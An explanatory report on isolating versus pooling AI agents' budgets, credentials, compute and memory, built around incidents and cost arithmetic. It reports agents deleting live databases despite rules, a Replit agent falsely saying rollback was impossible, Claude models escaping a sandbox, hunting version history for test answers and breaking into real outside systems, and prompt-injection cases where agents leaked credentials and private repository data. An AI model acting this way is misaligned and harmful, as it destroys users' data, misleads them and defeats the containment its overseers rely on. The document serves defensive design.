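# Isolated or pooled: how much AI agents should share budgets, credentials and compute

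## What agents share and how far a failure can reach

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools, such as running code or calling an online service. Organisations that run several agents, or give one agent several tasks, have to decide how much those tasks share. A pool is a budget, credential, machine or store that several tasks or agents may draw on. Isolation means giving each task its own resources, so that a failure in one task cannot use up or damage what belongs to another. Pooling makes agents more useful because they can move resources to the task that needs them, but it also makes some failures much worse because a failing task can use up or damage resources that other tasks need.

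Cloud-computing companies have long had to decide whether their customers share machines or get separate ones, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) now uses the same terms for AI agents. AWS's *Agent deployment models* describes a "siloed" deployment, in which each customer has dedicated agents and machines, a "pooled" one, in which all customers share compute, memory and services, and hybrids of the two. But the software now does more without supervision. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

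### Agents, tasks, tools and credentials

An AI agent acts on its own decisions, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists an agent's usual parts: a language model that interprets the situation and picks the next step, external tools, external data sources, memory, and planning workflows. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle pieces of a job.

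A task is one piece of work that someone gives an agent, such as paying an invoice or fixing a bug. A tool is any program or service the agent can call during a task, such as a web search or a payment system. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or access token, that lets its holder use granted permissions. If the credential is valid and the payment meets any rules the payment system has, the system makes the payment, even though it has no information about why the agent requested it.

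OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates why this matters more for agents than for people or older software. In its example, a firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse while invoices are being processed. An employee handling the invoices recognises that renewal is a new commitment and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because its rules do not cover renewals. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription will keep the invoices moving and attempt the payment. The vendor and the amount may both be within the permitted limits even though nobody at the firm has agreed to sign a contract.

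An agent's authority is the set of operations on resources that it can cause, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. This is usually wider than the permissions on its account. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an agent with no right to delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role, retrieve a stored administrator's password, or ask a less restricted service to delete it. Assessing an agent's authority therefore requires tracing these indirect routes as well.

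### Money, credentials, compute and memory

Agents pool four kinds of resource, and each kind fails in its own way.

The simplest thing for agents to share is money, along with model tokens, the units of text by which model providers meter and price their services. (Access tokens are unrelated; they are credentials.) With a shared budget, an agent on a hard task can spend what was left over from an easy one, but an agent stuck in a loop can also spend everything. OpenAI lists this among the failures that firms should test for, calling it "runaway or cascading execution". An outsider can also cause it deliberately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of "sponge attacks", which make a system use up its compute, memory or calls to outside services.

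Many organisations also let agents share credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports, from a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Only 36% give an agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). The categories overlap because one organisation may do several of these things. The identity-management vendor Aembit, which has an interest in the answers, sponsored the survey and helped write the questions.

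When an agent runs under its creator's identity, its users share the creator's access, even if nobody planned that. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of what worries the people who govern agents inside companies, reports that agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. A governance professional in healthcare gave the example of a colleague who is allowed to read patient records, builds an agent, and lets someone without that clearance use it. That person can then get at the records through the agent. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets all of its creator's access.

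Compute, the third kind, means the machines agents run on and the capacity to query a model. AWS lets a provider reserve model capacity for its premium customers while the rest draw on a common supply. Sharing saves money when demand is uneven, but heavy use by one customer or task can slow down everyone else, which is known as the "noisy neighbour" problem.

The last kind is data and memory: files, databases, and the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. Shared memory lets agents apply lessons from one task to another, but it also preserves mistakes and sabotage. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. If those instructions get into stored memory, the agent loads them every time it starts.

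When shared money or compute runs out, work stops. Credentials and data don't run out, but they can be compromised without anyone noticing. A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, and dozens of tasks can rely on a false entry in shared memory before anyone finds it. A spending cap therefore gives little protection against a stolen key, and replacing the key does not restore an empty budget. Because the risks differ in this way, a claim that two agents are isolated should specify which resource it refers to.

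### Blast radius and the chance of failure

Blast radius is the most damage that one failure can do, given everything the failing agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius. According to the article, safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more able and receive more access. A year before the article was written, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but such access is now routine there.

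An agent that fails once in ten years while holding the key to every customer record may ruin the firm, whereas one that fails every week but can only spoil a folder of scratch files is a nuisance. Better training makes both fail less often, but it doesn't reduce the number of customer records a failure can expose. The failure rate also depends on how persistent the attacker is. On one test of resistance to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try a hundred times.

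An agent's blast radius grows with the model's capability and with the access it is given. Anthropic's engineers treat this growth as almost inevitable, but only half of it is. Models become more capable whether or not a particular customer wants them to, while access is decided by whoever connects two tasks to one account, often for convenience.

Other writers draw the boundary slightly differently. Jarmak counts the resources and effects that a mistake or compromise can reach before someone or something has to authorise a further step. OpenAI separates three things. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once controls are in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can bring about before another independent decision. If an agent reads customer cases and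 drafts replies that a person must approve, the approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may leak by some other permitted route.

Approvals also shrink the blast radius only if the approver is paying attention. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted about 93% of permission requests, and that the more requests people saw, the less attention they gave to each one. Written instructions to the agent are weaker still, because "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", as Jarmak puts it. Telling an agent to leave the production database alone may well make an accident less likely, but the agent's credentials still give it the same access.

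### Three causes of failure

Anthropic's engineers sort the security risks of agents by where the trouble starts.

A failure may start with the user, through malice or carelessness. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and so erases the record of what happened on the network.

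A failure may start with the model, which takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Less capable models misread situations and make obvious errors. More capable ones make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an execution environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. With a large pool of shared resources, a more capable model will be able to do more useful work and also more harm.

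An outsider can also attack the agent, either by prompt injection or by conventional hacking of the software around the model. In another scenario from the six agencies, a firm gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Someone compromises one of the agent's minor tools and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

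Each cause has its own preventive measures, such as staff training, model training and input filters, and each measure misses some cases. A limit on how far a failure can reach works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. If a credential never enters the environment where the agent runs, no user, over-inventive model or attacker can steal it from there.

The causes are also hard to tell apart in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher used an email to trick an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instructions, but a legitimate user entered them and the model followed them, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing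 to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

### Two meanings of "capability"

Writers on this subject use "capability" in two senses, sometimes on the same page. In AI research, it means what a model or agent can accomplish. In computer security, it means an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it in stated ways. Anthropic's engineers use the first sense when they write that "capabilities and access expand", and come close to the second when they call an entry on a list of approved internet addresses a "capability grant". It is clearer to keep "capability" for what an agent can accomplish and to call the security object a capability token.

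An agent with less access can accomplish less, however good its model is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) states that tighter containment reduces both the blast radius of a failure and the agent's capability, so the designer has to find the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job. This is a version of least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions needed for the current job.

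Restricting agents too tightly causes problems. Jarmak cites a single self-report, one organisation's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents with overly narrow permissions reasoned from partial information, while agents with broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. Jarmak proposes giving agents broad read access but narrow write access. This helps with part of the problem, but an agent can disclose anything it can read.

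In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. In the survey that Zorz reported, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter listed an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that firms are reluctant to disrupt a useful workflow, so they put off restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

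### A firm with 25 tasks a day

Suppose a firm runs an agent service that handles 25 tasks a day. Some are supplier invoices to pay, some are customer refund requests, and some are changes to the firm's software to test. The same model works on all of them. The firm could set up the service in either of two ways with the same total budget.

| Resource | One shared account | 25 separate accounts |
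|---|---|---|
| Money and model tokens | One daily budget that any task may spend | The same total, divided into 25 equal shares |
| Credentials | One login for email, payments, code and customer records | One login per task, valid only for the systems that task needs |
| Compute | One group of machines | A separate sandbox with fixed capacity for each task |
| Data and memory | One store that every task reads and writes | One store per task |

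With the shared account, an agent whose software test turns out to be five times harder than expected can spend money left over from the refund requests. An agent paying an invoice can look up what another agent learned last week about the supplier's odd billing format. These are cross-task strategies, meaning plans that work only because an agent can move resources, access or knowledge from one task to another.

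Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text telling the agent to export the customer list. The agent doesn't need the list to pay an invoice, but the shared login gives it access. The hidden text may also end up in the common memory, where the other 24 tasks will read it. Even without an attacker, a test that fails and retries all morning can use up the shared budget and leave that afternoon's refund requests unanswered.

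With 25 accounts, the same email reaches an agent that has no access to customer records. The loss is smaller, but the agent might still pay a fraudulent invoice. The runaway test stops once it has spent its twenty-fifth of the budget, but the hard, legitimate test also stops, half finished, while other tasks end the day with money left over. The agent paying next week's invoice has to work out the supplier's billing format again. Someone must also issue, monitor and withdraw 25 logins, and a third of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey already did not know how often they changed their agents' credentials.

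Agents with separate accounts can still fail together. If one administrator's login can open all 25 accounts, a compromise of that login could affect the whole service. If all 25 agents run on the same model and read the same poisoned document, they may all make the same mistake at around the same time.

The firm can pool some resources and isolate others. It could pool machines, since the worst outcome there is mostly delay, and keep a separate login for every task that touches payments or customer records. It could give each task a fixed share of the budget and hold some money back for the hard ones.

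## What happened when agents held broad access

Few firms are that deliberate about what their agents share. Someone saves a key on a laptop, or lets test software use the live database, and nobody thinks about the shared access until an agent or a thief uses it.

### Live data within reach of a test task

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. The agent, which came with the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

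PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

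Crane and Railway agree that the token gave access to far more than its purpose required, but disagree about why. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway never warned him it could also delete databases, and that on Railway "every token is effectively root", with an administrator's unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one workspace and others to one project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious.

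Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right. The options Abdelwahab lists, apart from a login scheme meant for outside apps, limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete the production database. Crane was wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he seems to have been right that he couldn't get one just for domains.

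The Cursor agent that deleted a company's entire database found the API token on a developer's machine, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms. Nobody had granted the agent that token, though in a statement to ABC News, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted a fully permission API token" (quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

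Crane published his account before the data was recovered, when the volume's backups appeared to have been deleted with it. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had restored the missing data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved. Railway keeps disaster backups at a separate site, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS still lost most of a weekend, and its customers did a great deal of emergency work by hand.

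Several limits would have prevented the deletion or made it reversible. A capability token that permitted only domain changes could not have deleted the volume. A sandbox that excluded the developer's unrelated files would have kept the token out of the agent's reach. A delay would have allowed the mistake to be undone. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through the API had no such delay. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

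Written rules did not stop the agent. According to Crane, Cursor's standing instructions and his project's rules both prohibited destructive commands. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model generates such explanations on request, and they may not describe what led to the deletion.

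Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, whose product builds and hosts software from plain-language requests, had deleted another live database. The user, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, was partway through a 12-day experiment with the product and had told the agent to leave the code alone. An agent doing development work could change real records without a stray key because Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one.

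The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces a post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Masad also said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases. This would have limited the damage to development data, whether or not the agent obeyed its instructions.

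### A thief with hundreds of customers' tokens

In August 2025, an attacker stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chat agent on their websites. No agent made a mistake. Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect the chat agent to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one online service act inside another without a password, and Drift's cloud environment contained the tokens of many customers.

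According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August the attacker used them to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the attacker mainly wanted to collect more credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

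One of the victims, the internet-services company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours over the next few days counting records and checking how much data could be extracted at once. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach six days later, on 23 August. Some customers had pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

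The attacker drew on two pools of credentials, the tokens of many companies in Drift's environment and the credentials of many customers in Cloudflare's support archive. Cloudflare had installed Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the connection had enough access to export support cases in bulk. Narrower access would have exposed less, even with the same stolen token.

Okta also used Drift, but a different boundary protected it. The attacker tried a stolen token there and failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this restriction above all others. Okta sells identity-security products and gains from telling the story, but the comparison is informative because the same attacker tried the same kind of token against two companies and got into only one. Okta adds that many software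 providers don't offer the restriction.

The attacker also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker could access only the accounts somebody had connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while in September The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Neither figure is the number of companies that lost data, since the first covers potential exposure and the second covers public confirmations. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers used the same method again from late October, stealing tokens through another business application, Gainsight, and using them to get into Salesforce accounts.

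### One token for public and private code

A single token can also connect things that its user thinks of as separate. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's connector for AI agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Programmers keep their code on GitHub in public and private repositories, and the connector gives an agent access to the repositories that its user's token covers.

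Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that begins with an issue, a public bug report or request that anyone can file on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained hidden instructions for an agent. The repository's owner then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent followed the hidden instructions, collected information from the owner's private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one, where the attacker could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

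The researchers used their own demonstration repositories, so no real person lost anything. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes the attack as a proof of concept and notes that it exploited no bug in the connector. The agent could read the private repositories because it was working through the user's account. The application normally asks users to approve each action, but Invariant Labs points out that many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the agent does.

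*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines how much of this access the task required. With one common type of broad token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository open to the user. To summarise the issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools and access to that repository alone. A token with only those rights would have prevented the leak. But the user's next task might require writing code to fix a failing build, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user would have to keep issuing new tokens or go back to a broad one.

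Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells a product that enforces this rule. The user could keep the broad token, since the agent could no longer copy private material into a public repository within the same session. The rule would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, such as changing a shared library and then updating the program that relies on it.

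In August 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a narrower fix that scans for passwords, keys and similar secrets in what agents send to and from public repositories through the connector. This protects against one common kind of theft, but it would probably have missed a salary or a plan to move abroad, because neither looks like a credential.

### Two agents and an open-ended budget

The $47,000 loop is a widely repeated example of agents wasting shared money, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other cases. GetOnStack, a start-up, had built four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and the exchange continued for 11 days before anyone intervened. The company put the bill at $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the company's account and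 warns that it is also a sales pitch, because GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent this sort of failure.

The published weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, and the team stopped the loop in the fourth week. These total $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the reported $47,000 bill unexplained.

The story also gained details as it spread, though every version depends on one company's word. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it from a Medium post to a November 2025 article in Tech Startups. The article gave the four agents separate roles in research, analysis, verification and summary, which the Medium post had not mentioned. Anhaia, whose piece promotes a book about agents, repeats the weekly costs and insists that the total is real. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) then opened with the loop as an established event, citing Tech Startups.

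Agents can get stuck like this, though, and the remedy is simple. Ye and Tan compared eight software kits for building agents and found that all eight let developers limit both the number of steps and the running time. GetOnStack's agents had no step limit and no spending limit per conversation. A budget ledger could have enforced a spending limit before the loop used up money meant for other work.

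### Security tests with a live internet connection

Isolation can also fail because people believe it is in place and never check. In 2026, AI developers tested how well their models could break into computer systems. The targets were supposed to be simulations, and the testers told the models so. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

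Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Better judgement might therefore have prevented some of the harm. A network block would have prevented it even with poor judgement, provided someone had confirmed that the block worked by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test began.

### Shared resources and missing boundaries

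| Case | Shared resource | Outcome | Boundary that would have contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account, in a file the agent could read | Loss of the live database, then recovery within days | A token for domain changes only, or a delay before deletion |
| Replit, July 2025 | Database access common to development and the live service | Loss of the live database, then recovery | Separate databases |
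| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | One environment holding many customers' access tokens | Theft of data from many companies | Narrower tokens that work only from approved addresses |
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | One token for public and private repositories | Publication of private details, in a demonstration | A read-only token for one repository |
| Two-agent loop, 2025 | A model budget with no limit per conversation | A reported bill of $47,000 | A cap on steps or spending |
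| Security tests, 2026 | An internet connection that testers thought was absent | Entry into real outside systems | A network block that testers had checked |

Most of the software in these cases worked as designed. Railway's API accepted a valid token, the researchers needed no bug in GitHub's connector, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform behind the Drift thefts. A firm that looked only for software defects would have missed all three problems. To find them, it would have had to check what each token could do if the wrong person or agent used it.

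Both deleted databases were restored because usable copies survived the deletion. After its data was stolen, Cloudflare could replace 104 tokens, but it could not undo the exposure of its customers' support requests. Backups and delays are therefore a good defence against an agent deleting data but offer almost no protection against disclosure.

The boundaries would also have interfered with useful work to very different degrees. PocketOS's agent had no legitimate use for a production token while it worked in staging, and Lemkin gained nothing from an agent that could change live records during a freeze, so removing that access would have disrupted almost no useful work. A broad GitHub token, however, lets users move between repositories without creating another credential each time, and Drift was useful precisely because it connected to customers' other systems. The incidents make a strong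 case for removing access that no task needs, but a weaker one for splitting up access that several tasks use.

### Why these cases became known

Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume, apparently through the same API command, and asked for any surviving copy in a support forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Nothing in the thread suggests that an AI agent was involved. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who don't set up their own, so the publicity may have helped PocketOS get its data back.

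Incident collections have the same bias and add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, records "permanent data loss" for a database that Lemkin restored. Anyone who tallied such entries to compare the harm from different agents would count that loss as permanent. Vendors' incident lists need the same caution, particularly when the vendor sells the remedy.

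There is also no count of the agents that held broad access and did no harm. Such agents are probably common, given the excess access that respondents reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, so the handful of known disasters could mean that the failure rate is low. It could also mean that most failures never become public. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a leak, and some don't know they have had one. Cloudflare learned of its own only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Firms can learn from these cases how far one failure may reach, but not how often to expect one.

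Post-mortems also leave out the benefits of broad access, because nobody writes one when an agent fixes a fault that it could only have fixed with a broad token.

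## What pooling adds

Evidence that sharing helps has to come from arithmetic and experiments. A larger budget can improve results whether or not agents share it, so a fair test of pooling must hold total spending constant.

### A smaller reserve for uneven demand

Suppose the firm with 25 tasks a day spends an average of $40 on each, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $20. The firm can't tell in advance which tasks will be expensive, so it has to reserve more than $40 for each.

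With separate budgets, the firm gives each task its mean cost m plus a safety margin of z standard deviations s, so the total budget for n tasks is n(m + zs). If the firm chooses z = 2, each task gets $80 and the total is $2,000.

With a pool, the firm needs a safety margin only for the total, where cheap tasks partly offset expensive ones. If the costs are independent, their variances add up to ns², so the standard deviation of the total is s√n. The reserve is then nm + zs√n, or $1,000 + (2 × $20 × 5) = $1,200. The safety margin falls from $40 per task to $8.

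Costs are often correlated, however, because a price rise, a month-end rush or an outage that makes every agent retry raises many of them at once. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the pool needs nm + zs√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Arrangement | Correlation between tasks | Total reserve | Reserve per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | Any | $2,000 | $80 |
| Pool | 0 | $1,200 | $48 |
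| Pool | 0.5 | About $1,721 | About $69 |
| Pool | 1 | $2,000 | $80 |

At a correlation of 0.5, most of the saving is gone, and the reserve per task cannot fall below about $68 however many tasks join the pool.

The $2,000 in separate budgets and the $1,200 pool also carry different risks of running out. If costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each separate budget has about a 2.3% chance of running out on a given day. With 25 independent tasks, the chance that at least one runs out is about 44%. The pool has a 2.3% chance of running out. The firm would need about $2,560 in separate budgets to reduce the chance of any task running out to that level. But if the pool does run out, every task that still needs money stops, whereas a task with its own $80 is unaffected by what the others spend.

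The formula works less well when spending is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few tasks cost many times the average. A single task can then dominate the total, and a standard deviation estimated from ordinary days will be too low. In the most extreme distributions, the standard deviation isn't finite. If 24 tasks cost $40 each, the $1,200 pool has $240 left for the 25th. That covers a task that costs six times the average, which an $80 budget would have stopped, but not one that costs $500.

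A runaway task can spend the pool's entire $1,200, but only $80 if it has its own budget. Pooling therefore cuts the reserve by 40% but lets one failure use up 15 times as much money. A cap on each task's spending would reduce the damage if the system can enforce it while several agents are spending at once. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) mention a small example in which one of their colleagues' students accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

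### Shared machines at Google

Companies shared machines for the same reason long before they had AI agents. In 2015, Google's engineers published estimates for Borg, the system that assigned the company's programs to machines. They calculated how many machines each of several real workloads would need if kept together and if divided up. Many organisations ran user-facing services and background jobs in separate clusters of machines, but doing so at Google would have required 20–30% more machines in the median cluster. The services reserved capacity for rare spikes in demand and usually left it idle, so Borg lent it to background jobs. Giving each of the heaviest users a separate cluster would have required 20–150% more machines.

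Programs ran slightly slower in shared clusters, where processors needed about 3% more cycles per instruction than in dedicated ones. This slowdown was small compared with the saving in machines. When Borg had allocated too much capacity and a machine ran short, it slowed or killed background jobs and left the important services alone. A firm whose tasks are all urgent would have no background jobs to slow or kill. Google was also running ordinary software on an enormous scale, so the size of its saving is a poor guide to what 25 agents would save.

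### Moving compute to the tasks that can use it

Agents that pool compute can also get more work done. A model can often solve a hard problem if it gets more attempts or more time to reason, but the benefit varies by question. According to *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), some questions need only one attempt, some benefit greatly from more, and others can't be solved at any budget. Dividing compute equally gives easy questions more than they need and leaves too little for the hard but solvable ones.

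Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, tested an alternative to giving every question an equal share of compute. Their program gives each unsolved question one attempt, has a checker score the answers, drops the questions that pass and repeats with the rest. Suppose there are 25 questions, and the model's success rate falls in equal steps from every attempt on the easiest to one attempt in 25 on the hardest. Trying each question until the model solves it takes about 95 attempts on average. Giving every question the 25 attempts that the hardest one needs on average takes 625. Zuo and Zhu prove a general version of this result, in which equal shares waste more compute as the hardest question gets harder relative to the rest.

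Their experiments gave smaller gains, which depended on how answers were checked. On a set of 500 maths questions, the share with at least one correct answer rose by up to 11 percentage points for the same number of attempts. But the program still had to pick out the correct answer, and the share of correct final answers rose by only 1.4 to 3.4 points. On programming questions, where running the code shows for certain whether an answer is right, the gains were between 6 and 11 points. The models were small, and today's best models would have less room to improve on these questions.

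The effect was larger for agents that worked through whole coding tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded attempts at 500 tasks under a shared budget of 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Allocating the budget by each task's estimated difficulty solved 162, close to the 173 that an allocator with perfect information about difficulty would have solved.

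Such an allocator weighs a task's chance of success against its cost, so when money is tight it funds the tasks that are cheap and likely to succeed, which aren't necessarily the hard ones. Zuo and Zhu's program has money left for the hard questions only because the easy ones finish early. If the firm pools its budget to complete as many tasks as possible, its most difficult refund request may never get funded.

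Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried to save money by stopping attempts that seemed to be failing. This didn't help, because early in an attempt the monitoring software could barely distinguish failures from successes at the same task. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping attempts early would have begun to help at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The results come from replays of coding work, but they suggest that whoever manages a shared budget should concentrate on choosing which tasks to fund and be slow to cancel one that has just started.

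Some kinds of work gain almost nothing from moving an allowance between tasks. *PORA* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to spend more on reasoning. It solved 93 of 126 coding problems, compared with 92 when it always spent more, and used about half as many tokens. In simulated retail customer service, it completed 29 of 40 tasks, compared with 28 both when it always spent more and when it always saved, and all three versions used nearly the same number of tokens. Moving the allowance between tasks gains nothing if a larger allowance changes neither an agent's spending nor its results.

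### Larger budgets that agents fail to use

A pool lets an agent use more resources on a task, but the agent still has to use them well. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Liu and colleagues in which a larger allowance of tool calls did not by itself improve a search agent's results. Large models could make better use of the allowance when the system told them their total and remaining budget and had them plan and check their work.

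Lamb and colleagues told small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, how much of their budget was left at every turn, but the models still struggled to finish within it. Training them with penalties for overspending substantially raised the share of tasks they completed within budget. The improvement carried over to budgets they had not seen in training.

Agents can also stop too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent a budget of 5 million tokens. Many used it all, and some of those did much better once the researchers removed the cut-off. But in one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. It had opened a file, ignored a warning that it was seeing only part of the contents, and concluded that the job contained 49 items when it contained millions. Tokens from another agent's budget would have made no difference, because the agent needed to notice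 its mistake.

It may be better to have a conventional algorithm divide the budget than a model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a method called ZEBRA, in which a model estimates how much quality each stage of a project would gain from a given amount of spending, and a conventional optimisation algorithm then divides the budget. This preserved more of the quality of a run with unlimited money than having a model divide the budget directly, and the advantage grew as the budget got tighter. However, *ZEBRA* (2026) deals with the connected stages of one job, such as planning and testing a program. The method has not been shown to work for separate tasks that compete for the same money, such as a firm's invoices and refund requests.

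### Agent teams at equal cost

When several agents work on one job, they share its budget and usually exchange messages. Such teams often beat a single agent, but they also make many more model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the effect of working together from the effect of spending more:

team − single attempt = (team − independent attempts at equal cost) + (independent attempts at equal cost − single attempt)

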